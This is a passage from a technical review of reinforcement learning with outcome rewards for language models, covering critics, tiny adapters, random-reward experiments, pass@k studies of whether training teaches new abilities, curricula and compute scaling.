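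This is a good answer to the claim that machine learning has no counterpart to what the founder does, but it assumes the founder already has a sound value function. A chess program can build one from millions of games, but someone starting a first company has no results of their own to learn from and must judge from other people's companies and other parts of life. That depends on generalising well from one situation to another, and later in the interview Sutton said we have no methods that are good at it.

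Patel then asked whether temporal-difference learning has enough bandwidth to pick up all the context that a new employee absorbs about clients and the company. Sutton was at first unsure, then restated the worry as the reward seeming too small for all an agent has to learn. He answered that "we learn from all the data," not only from the reward. His standard agent has a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a perception component that works out the agent's situation, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions. The agent learns the transition model from everything it senses, including the reward, which is a small but crucial part.

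Sutton thus agrees with the critics about the reward but denies that it limits reinforcement learning as such. He thinks current language models lack the transition model too, because they learn to predict what a person would say, not what the world will do in response. ECHO, which trains agents to predict terminal output, is a step in the direction he describes.

A value function is a weaker answer to the complaint about information. If it learns only from final results, it can combine the results of many episodes to locate the step that mattered, but it adds no information about the task beyond what those episodes and results contained. It also provides only evaluative feedback, meaning a reward or a penalty. An interview in Communications of the ACM with Sutton and his long-time collaborator Andrew Barto distinguishes this from instructive feedback, which tells the learner what it should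 have done. A score of −0.75 on the sign error shows where the solution went wrong but doesn't supply the correct line, as the review Karpathy has in mind would.

### Why developers dropped the critic, and attempts to bring it back

In language-model training, the value function is a second network called the critic. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the default methods for language models are GRPO and its relatives, which have no critic, whereas methods with a value function dominate elsewhere in reinforcement learning because plain policy gradients are so noisy. One reason for leaving out the critic is the extra memory it needs.

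Critics also worked badly on long reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that ordinary PPO inevitably failed there, as answers got shorter and scores fell from the start of training. It traces the failure to biases in the critic, which developers commonly initialized from a reward model because both networks score text. Using a group average instead of a critic avoids this kind of bias.

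Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested whether a critic's estimates follow changes in the chance of success within a response. They took 64 responses to maths problems, stopped each at 19 points, and had the model finish it at least 128 times from each point to measure the chance of a correct answer. That chance often jumped or fell sharply within a response, while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat. This took more than 150,000 continuations, which shows why developers don't measure the value of every step this way.

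They attribute part of the flatness to the training target. With one reward at the end and no discounting, every position in a response has the same target, R, and the critic's average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of vₜ within the response

where vₜ is the estimate at token t and v̄ is its average over the response. The second part penalises any variation between steps. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the true probabilities would still give the lowest error, so this is a problem of learning from limited samples. Neighbouring positions also share almost all their text, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update thousands of times.

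One fix is to train the critic at only three or four points in each response. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% across seven maths benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for ordinary PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. The gain was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 50.5%, compared with 48.5% for PPO and 47.9% for GRPO. Training the critic at three random points did slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so the benefit depends on the location of the points as well as their small number.

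Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that ordinary critics also do too little computation, because they must turn a half-finished solution into a number in a single pass. When the researchers trained such critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were hardly more accurate. They built a critic that reasons in writing before it scores the model's chances of success from 0 to 10. This critic needs information about the model it is judging, since a stronger model is more likely to complete the same half-finished proof. GPT-5, given only a prompt, had an average squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

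Training with this critic brought the average score on six maths benchmarks to 51.9%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for an improved PPO with an ordinary critic. Each iteration took about 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO. The critic's estimates for single steps are still rough. Given eight possible next segments of a solution, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for a random guess.

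Other work in 2026 suggests that many of the failures come from how developers train the critic. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) traces one failure to discarding attempts that hit the length limit. If the critic never sees those attempts, training can raise the success rate among finished answers while more and more answers go unfinished. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several fixes, including keeping the critic's estimates within the range of possible rewards. Using a single response per question, it matches or beats group-based training. That weakens Karpathy's point about hundreds of attempts at one problem, since a critic can carry over what it learned from other problems. However, the comparison counts only attempts, not the critic's computation and memory, and the evidence covers only maths and rubric-based rewards.

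## Experiments that shrink the reward information or the weight update

If final results carry so little information, a training run should need only a very small change to the weights. Researchers have tested this by limiting how much the weights can change. They have also reduced the information in the reward, in some cases by replacing it with a coin flip. Most of the experiments use maths problems.

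### Rank-1 adapters

A LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each. If W is one of those matrices, with d rows and k columns, the model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling constant. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so each entry of the added matrix is one number from B times one number from A, scaled by α. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 1 requires training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

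Schulman's team at Thinking Machines Lab compared such adapters with full training, which can change every weight. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and on the harder MATH set, trying a range of learning rates (step sizes) for each setup. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise. A larger run with Qwen3-8B gave almost identical learning curves at every rank, and similar scores on AIME problems that were not in the training data. In supervised training, small adapters did worse than full training once they reached their capacity.

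This result fits the one-bit argument but is a weak test of it. The MATH run supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Schulman cites an estimate that models can store two bits per parameter, which would give the adapter room for 6 million bits. Even if every attempt had supplied ten bits, the total would have been at most 3.2 million, so the adapter would probably still have matched full training.

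In a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab results, Hugging Face engineers trained a different model, SmolLM3-3B, for 500 steps. They found that the rank-1 reward curve matched the curve for full training, but they compared rewards during training, not scores on new problems.

A more informative experiment varies the amount of feedback. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density* (Gernitis) trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH twice, once with a pass-or-fail reward and once with a larger model grading every token. If the rank an adapter needs depended on the number of bits in the feedback, the denser feedback should have required a higher rank. With the pass-or-fail reward, rank 1 reached 55.0% and full fine-tuning reached 55.3%, up from 37.5% before training. With a grade on every token, rank 1 reached 42.7% and full fine-tuning 42.0%. Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning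 in both cases, so its success with pass-or-fail rewards is not evidence that the model learned only a few bits from them.

Gernitis concluded that information content does not determine the adapter size, but his runs were too small to settle that. Each run had 1,600 episodes of up to 1,536 tokens, or about 2.5 million tokens in total if every episode reached the limit. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million parameters and can store about 2 million bits, so even the information from the dense feedback may have fit in it. He also tested on only 100 problems, too few to detect a difference of a few points.

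Small adapters may work for a reason unrelated to storage. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, found that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters drifted further from their starting behaviour as the rank rose. A low rank seems to limit this drift, and in Kazakov and Javat's *Structure Over Scale* (2026), accuracy collapsed without that limit. They trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems, and it scored 79% at rank 1, 73% at rank 64 and 5% at rank 128. Schulman's team saw no such collapse at high ranks, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training.

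The same recipe barely worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, which stayed below 4% on these problems even with their best adapters. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the amount of pretraining matters, since Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and the other two on about 15 trillion, but the models differ in many other ways. A simpler possibility is that the weaker models almost never solved the problems before training, which would have given GRPO little reward signal.

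### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the main directions of each weight matrix and trains only a short list of numbers, v₁ to vᵤ, that controls how to remix them:

W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Many layers can share the same list. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each for the whole model, the update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

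Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained only 13 parameters, and to 95% when they trained 120. The 13-parameter run scored about 90,000 attempts, but its update could hold only 208 bits. This is much stronger evidence that a few bits can be enough to raise a score than the rank-1 result is.

Ordinary training may store far more than a few bits without this test detecting it, and on harder problems training more parameters helped. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on the hardest MATH problems, its average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, to 53.2% with 196 and to 55.2% with full training. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two thirds of the full gain.

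Some of the reported gain on GSM8K may also have little to do with reasoning. The paper takes its starting scores for the harder benchmarks from earlier work, in which the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%. Differences in prompts and scoring can easily produce a gap of that size. A rise from 88.2% to 91% or 92% is small. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer answers.

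The results also depended on the model. Qwen2.5 needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 for the same performance, and Llama hardly improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer. All the tasks were maths problems.

Supervised training did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to how each method separates useful information from noise. A worked solution contains many details that don't matter, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce them all. In reinforcement learning, such details tend to cancel out, so a tiny update can be devoted to what matters.

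In this comparison, however, the supervised runs differed in two ways. They had feedback on every token, and they used solutions that the model had not written. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, kept the per-token feedback but applied it to the model's own text. They trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, using an ordinary LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, and then had a student with a TinyLoRA write its own attempts while the teacher supplied a target for every token. On maths, the student earned about 10% more reward in training than a TinyLoRA that learned directly from final results over the same number of steps. Per-token feedback can therefore work with a tiny update when it applies to the model's own text, which suggests that using solutions the model had not written was a large part of the problem for supervised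 training.

Zhu and colleagues then rounded each trained number to one of five values. The compressed students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, so the finding extends beyond maths. The team also proved a lower limit on each student's expected accuracy on new problems of the same kind, after subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the update. In three of the four fields the penalty was 7 to 8 points, which by their formula corresponds to an update of roughly a kilobyte. That is enough to store the solution, but finding it may take more, since the teacher was free to use far more capacity.

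### Sparse updates and rounding

Even when reinforcement learning can change every weight, many seem to stay the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, including 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated two of their own runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models, with equal or better test scores.

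Much of this sparsity comes from rounding, so it does not directly show how little the model learned. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Rounding can erase a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the gradients are dense and that the small learning rates used in reinforcement learning keep most changes below this threshold. In measurements for *AuroraRL* (2026), only 1.27% of the weights that changed in one step at 32-bit precision still showed a change in BF16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same gap between the two formats in five training setups.

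The gap is widest for a single step, because small changes can add up in the 32-bit copy until they become visible. Counts over a whole run also depend on how unchanged weights are measured. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a measure designed for BF16 and finds less sparsity in recent models than Mukherjee and colleagues reported, with only 36% of weights unchanged in one case.

Sparse updates can still have high rank, and rank is what LoRA restricts. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. A rank-1 adapter that matches full training must therefore reach similar behaviour through a different change to the weights. The number of changed weights is also a very poor measure of the number of bits learned. Training changed 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights, or about 94 billion, but the results of its training episodes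 supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

### One problem, and rewards that say nothing

Other researchers reduced the training data or the reward without restricting the weight update. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem. The model's score on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

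Training on one problem could supply more than one bit of information, because the model kept making new attempts and each attempt got a reward. But those rewards concerned a single answer, so the model could not have learned much mathematics from them. Of the 37.6-point gain, all but 8.6 points came from putting answers into the format that the grader expected. Encouraging more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score by 27.4 points.

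*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, went further by testing random rewards, which carry no information about the task. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Che and colleagues' agents, described earlier, also improved when coin flips decided their rewards.

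Random rewards should have no effect on average in the plain policy gradient, by the cancellation argument of the previous section. *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect they do have to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can shift a token's probability. If the limit is a fifth in either direction, rewards stop raising the probability of a 1% token once it reaches 1.2%. The upper limit for a 90% token would be 108%, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit restrains it. Over many random rewards, clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

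Whether that helps depends on the model's existing behavior. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python code in its reasoning in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and those answers were more often right. Training raised the share to over 90%, even with random rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which lacked this useful behavior, gained little or nothing from the same training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered another explanation, which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen the MATH-500 test problems in pretraining, and almost any training might have helped it recall them. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but it could not do so for any problem in a benchmark published after the model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady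 improvement.

Both explanations can be true, and they weaken any conclusion about information that rests on Qwen2.5 and familiar maths tests. The result from training only thirteen parameters is less remarkable when random rewards can produce much of the gain. The rank-1 result from Thinking Machines Lab is safer, because Schulman's team chose Llama for its main tests to avoid the effects of Qwen's maths-heavy pretraining.

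### Random changes to the weights

If useful behaviour lies so close to a pretrained model, random search might find it. *Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, 2026) describes a random search method from MIT that adds noise to the weights to make many slightly different copies of the model, tests each copy on the task, keeps the best, and combines their answers by vote. The iterative version trains one model to imitate the text generated by the selected copies, then searches again around that model.

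With OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, a single model reached 92.9% after four rounds. Evolution strategies, an older method that moves the weights towards the copies that score well, levelled off just below 89% with the same computation. Gan and Isola report that their method also beat PPO and GRPO.

Choosing the best copy out of a thousand takes 10 bits of information, and choosing the best ten takes 78, no matter how many problems are used to score the copies. The noise contains no information about the task. If a selection with so few bits improves a model, the improvement must have been easy to find. Random search therefore demonstrates this more cleanly than a small adapter does, but so far the iterative version has been tested on only one model and one set of easy problems, where a change of habit or format may account for much of the gain.

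### Millidge's explanation

In a July 2026 essay, Millidge tries to explain why reinforcement learning can transform a model's performance within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, even though it receives so few bits. He argues that pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them are noise for any one task. Reinforcement learning has a much higher signal-to-noise ratio, and it starts from a model that needs only a brief, precise adjustment.

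The account also explains why earlier reinforcement learning was so slow. A program learning an Atari game from scratch had to learn everything from the score, including how to interpret the screen, so it needed an enormous amount of play. Adding parameters didn't help much because the score provided too little information to train them. A language model, by contrast, has already learned most of what it needs before reinforcement learning starts.

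The results with tiny updates and random search support the claim that the model needs only a small change. They give weaker support to the claim that the few bits in the reward are informative about which change to make, since random rewards carry no such information and still produced most of the gain in one well-known case. Even if an episode's result contains only relevant information, the update computed from it is noisy, for the reasons given in the previous section.

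Millidge argues that the relevance of the bits to the task matters more than their number. His main evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients. Imitation computes a loss on every token, so he reasons that it should win easily if the number mattered most. But the two methods are much closer than that. In REINFORCE, a baseline of zero gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0, which is exactly imitation of the successes. Gan and Isola make the same point about the imitation step in their own method.

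In the earlier example of two successes and six failures, imitation uses weights of 1 and 0, and GRPO without the division uses +0.75 and −0.25. Each GRPO weight is 0.25 lower because the group's mean is subtracted. On average, this subtraction shortens the update by an eighth and leaves its direction unchanged. When the attempts are fresh, imitation and policy gradients therefore use the same results and change the model in the same direction on average, and imitation provides no additional information about which tokens were right.

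GRPO and imitation of successful attempts can still perform differently in practice. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, GRPO does nothing, while imitation reinforces all eight and adds noise. Developers who imitate successes also often reuse them for many updates, after the model has changed. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that training only on fresh successes came close to GRPO on maths. Models trained this way learned faster at first but fell behind later, as their attempts became less varied. Mukherjee and colleagues found that imitating selected successes left most weights unchanged, as reinforcement learning did. They attribute this mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself.

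Millidge may be right that imitation often does worse, but that doesn't mean policy gradients have a better objective, because the two objectives are the same when the model imitates its own fresh attempts. His argument is stronger against supervised training on other people's text, where the model has to learn a lot that is unrelated to success.

Millidge expects reinforcement learning to fail when the model has too much to learn from a few bits, as when it learns a language from scratch. He uses this to explain why mid-training, a stage in which developers continue pretraining on text that resembles the later tasks, is becoming more important. Mid-training supplies most of the information and raises the pass rate until there are successes for outcome rewards to reinforce.

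## Experiments on whether outcome rewards teach new abilities

If Millidge is right that reinforcement learning only makes a brief adjustment to a pretrained model, a trained model should solve few problems that its base model could not. The best-known evidence against this is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose AIME 2024 score rose to 77.9% without any worked solutions to imitate.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek's paper, published four months later, was the first open demonstration that a model could learn to reason at length from checks on its final answers. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. The team suspected that such solutions would limit the model, because human-written solutions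 often omit the checking and rethinking that led to them.

During training, the model's answers grew steadily longer. It checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, though it received no reward specifically for doing either. By the end, it scored 95.9% on MATH-500 and 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it ranked above about 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its AIME score to 86.7%.

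R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the company first trained on thousands of readable examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training. R1 barely beat R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8%, but was much better at programming and at following instructions. Other developers then used far more compute for the method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and notes that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

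DeepSeek did not claim that these skills came from rewards alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It could therefore already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones. A higher score on single attempts could reflect either a new ability or more reliable use of an old one.

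### The pass@k test

To separate the two, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. If its pass rate on a problem is p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark score is the average over all its problems. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves A in 20% of attempts and B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but makes the model drop the unusual approach that B needs.

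| Model | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 49% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model succeeds four times as often on a single attempt, but it solves half as many problems when given 256 attempts. Its pass@k stops rising because extra attempts at B never succeed.

Which score matters depends on whether someone can check the attempts. A programmer with a full set of tests can run 256 programs and keep the one that passes. If there is no way to check, one right answer among 255 wrong ones is of little use, and giving the right answer reliably is most of what a user would call an ability.

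### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than the base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, the average pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

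Yue and colleagues found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions the trained model had written, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and do not teach it new ways to reason.

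Even after training with current methods, the model does not reliably solve most of the problems that the base model can solve with many attempts. Across six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. The bit argument predicts this kind of difference, because a full solution from a stronger model contains far more information than a verdict on the student's own attempt.

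To explain why training on some problems can make others unsolvable, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that training mainly changes the choice. Suppose a base model uses algebra 50% of the time, case-by-case analysis 30% and exhaustive search 20%. If the training problems favour the first two equally, then in their idealised model training ends with algebra at 62.5%, case analysis at 37.5% and search at zero. Similar-looking problems that only case analysis solves become a little easier, while the pass rate on those that only search solves falls from 20% to zero.

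They looked for this shift by sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers had used. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to tell whether such strategies are new, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time will be missing from 16 answers in 72% of cases.

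### Longer training

One reply, relayed in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), is that many runs end after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore. The 2025 project ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") trained for longer and on a wider range of tasks. Its team reported new reasoning patterns and broader coverage, mostly on tasks where the starting model did badly, but also lower pass@k on some other tasks.

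Training for longer without changing the method is not enough to teach new abilities. In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell as training continued. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a follow-up to ProRL, describes a run whose programming scores suddenly dropped when the team extended it. In other runs, progress stalled while the model rapidly drifted away from its reference copy. The team recovered by replacing the reference copy with the current model and resetting the optimizer's state.

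The objection about training length still applies to some of the newest evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, though their large batches brought the total to about 1.6 million episodes, almost a third as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In maths, they usually found that training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024, as in the 2025 study.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another reply is that pass@k overstates the ability of base models because it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

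Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. They call this score CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO scored higher on this measure than its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts per problem up to 1,024. The difference was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

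They also explain why a reward based only on the final answer can still improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly. Those attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and attempts with flawed reasoning reach it 20% of the time, so the overall pass rate is 41%. Without division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.90 − 0.41 = +0.49 for an attempt with correct reasoning and 0.20 − 0.41 = −0.21 for one with flawed reasoning. Training therefore reinforces correct reasoning on average, as long as it succeeds more often than flawed reasoning.

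This applies the averaging argument from the earlier discussion of credit to whole solutions. It shows that sound reasoning becomes more common on the training problems, but not that the model couldn't reason that way before. The effect is also incomplete. In a rerun of DAPO's training, Wen and colleagues found that after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding results does not ensure that the written reasoning can be checked or that the answer depends on it.

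Lucky guesses cannot explain all of the lost coverage in the original finding. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the school-level set GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six, respectively. These samples are small, but people checked the solutions, whereas Wen's result relies on checks by a small model that could favor the explicit style of trained models. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a guess will almost never pass every test.

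### Tasks the base model almost never solves

The clearest gains in coverage come on problems where the base model's coverage is low. Cheng and colleagues trained their Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems and tested it on BoxNet, a computer-generated planning task. The training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%, and raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) from 34.0% to 51.0%. A Gemma 3 model trained on the same maths problems also improved its pass@1024, but its pass@1 fell.

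The trained Qwen model could thus solve problems that its base model had failed in all 1,024 attempts, but that doesn't prove that training created a new strategy. If training raises the pass rate on a problem from 0.01% to 0.5%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 99%, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. No finite number of failed attempts can show that an ability was absent rather than very rare. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. The claim that every solution already exists in the base model is therefore less informative than it sounds, and it is more useful to ask how rare a solution can be before training with outcome rewards fails to find it.

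If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, each result carries only about 0.0015 bits of information on average. With attempts of 12,000 tokens, the model writes about 120 million tokens for each success. Nearly every group of 16 or 64 attempts fails completely and so produces no update.

Patel infers that outcome rewards can do little except strengthen what a pretrained model already does fairly often. This explains the usual pass@k result well, but it holds only when each problem is considered separately. The BoxNet model's pass rate rose without any rewards for BoxNet, because something it had learned from maths carried over. A developer could then have trained it on BoxNet directly, with far more successes to reinforce. Each stage of training can thus help a model solve the next set of problems often enough to train on them.

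That transfer is unreliable, however. The same maths training had opposite effects on the Qwen and Gemma models on many tasks outside maths. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed its effect on the model's coverage on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

### Raising the pass rate first

A curriculum orders problems so that the model always has some it can sometimes solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort problems by how many attempts the current model needs before its first success. "Frontier" problems take 33 to 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems stay unsolved after 256. They then choose the hardest training range that still has enough solvable problems to produce groups with both successes and failures. After a round of GRPO they measure again, because problems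 that were Beyond may have become Frontier.

Before each round of reinforcement learning, the model imitates a teacher's solutions to ten Frontier and ten Beyond problems. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

This is among the strongest evidence that training can give a model new abilities, but the gains can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone because the teacher's solutions also contributed. Even twenty solutions per round can supply a lot of information. If a solution is 2,000 tokens long and each token gives the model half a bit of new information, one solution supplies 1,000 bits, at least as much as 1,000 pass-or-fail results. The solutions also supply this information on the problems where pass-or-fail results provide almost none.

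Khatri and colleagues found that a curriculum mainly changed how quickly a model approached its final performance and had little effect on that performance. The two results are compatible because choosing among the same questions does not give the model solutions it could not have found otherwise.

Self-play can achieve more with outcome rewards alone, because the opponent improves along with the program and keeps its win rate near 50%. A Go program can therefore discover strategies that it would never have found by chance at the start of training. A maths problem has a fixed difficulty, so a language model needs a person or another model to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

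For agents, which act over many steps, developers often raise the pass rate through mid-training on recorded sessions of people or other models using a computer. Small improvements in each step have a large effect on the whole. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it:

| Reliability of each step | Pass rate for the task | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.06% |
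| 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.9% |

At 60% reliability, a developer would have to run about 1,700 groups to find one with a success, while at 80%, one group in six would contain a success. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is usually less extreme. In the terminal experiments described earlier, GRPO reached a higher score with a model that had first imitated expert attempts than with two models that had not, though some of that difference comes from the imitation itself.

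Imitation also has a drawback, since it can weaken a model's abilities outside the training subject. According to the strategy argument, outcome rewards reinforce every strategy that works on the training problems, whereas imitation reinforces only those in the demonstrations. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on maths solutions written by a Qwen model, it got worse at everything they tested outside maths. Qwen3, whose usual outputs were closer to the teacher's, declined less.

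### How returns scale with compute

If low information per episode limits what training can achieve, extra computation should bring disappointing returns. Khatri and colleagues measured those returns in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They found that the average pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate the curve approaches as C grows. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, a run at ten times C_mid has made 91% of its possible gain.

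A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the average pass rate over the next 50,000. The run lasted 7,400 steps, about three and a half times as long as ProRL's. This shows that long training can be stable and predictable, at least over a doubling of compute. It doesn't settle whether outcome rewards teach new abilities, because the curve tracks the average pass rate, and the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

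Some much-debated choices, such as whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation, made little difference to the ceiling, but calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. That change adds no information to the rewards, so a lack of information in them cannot have caused the lower ceiling. Larger models also had higher ceilings.

The bit argument may still explain part of the levelling off. If a model always solved 61% of its training problems and never solved the rest, all attempts in each group would get the same reward, and training would stop with 39% of the problems unsolved. Real models don't get that far, but Yue and colleagues saw a shift in this direction. After training, more problems had pass rates near 100%, and more had a pass rate of zero.

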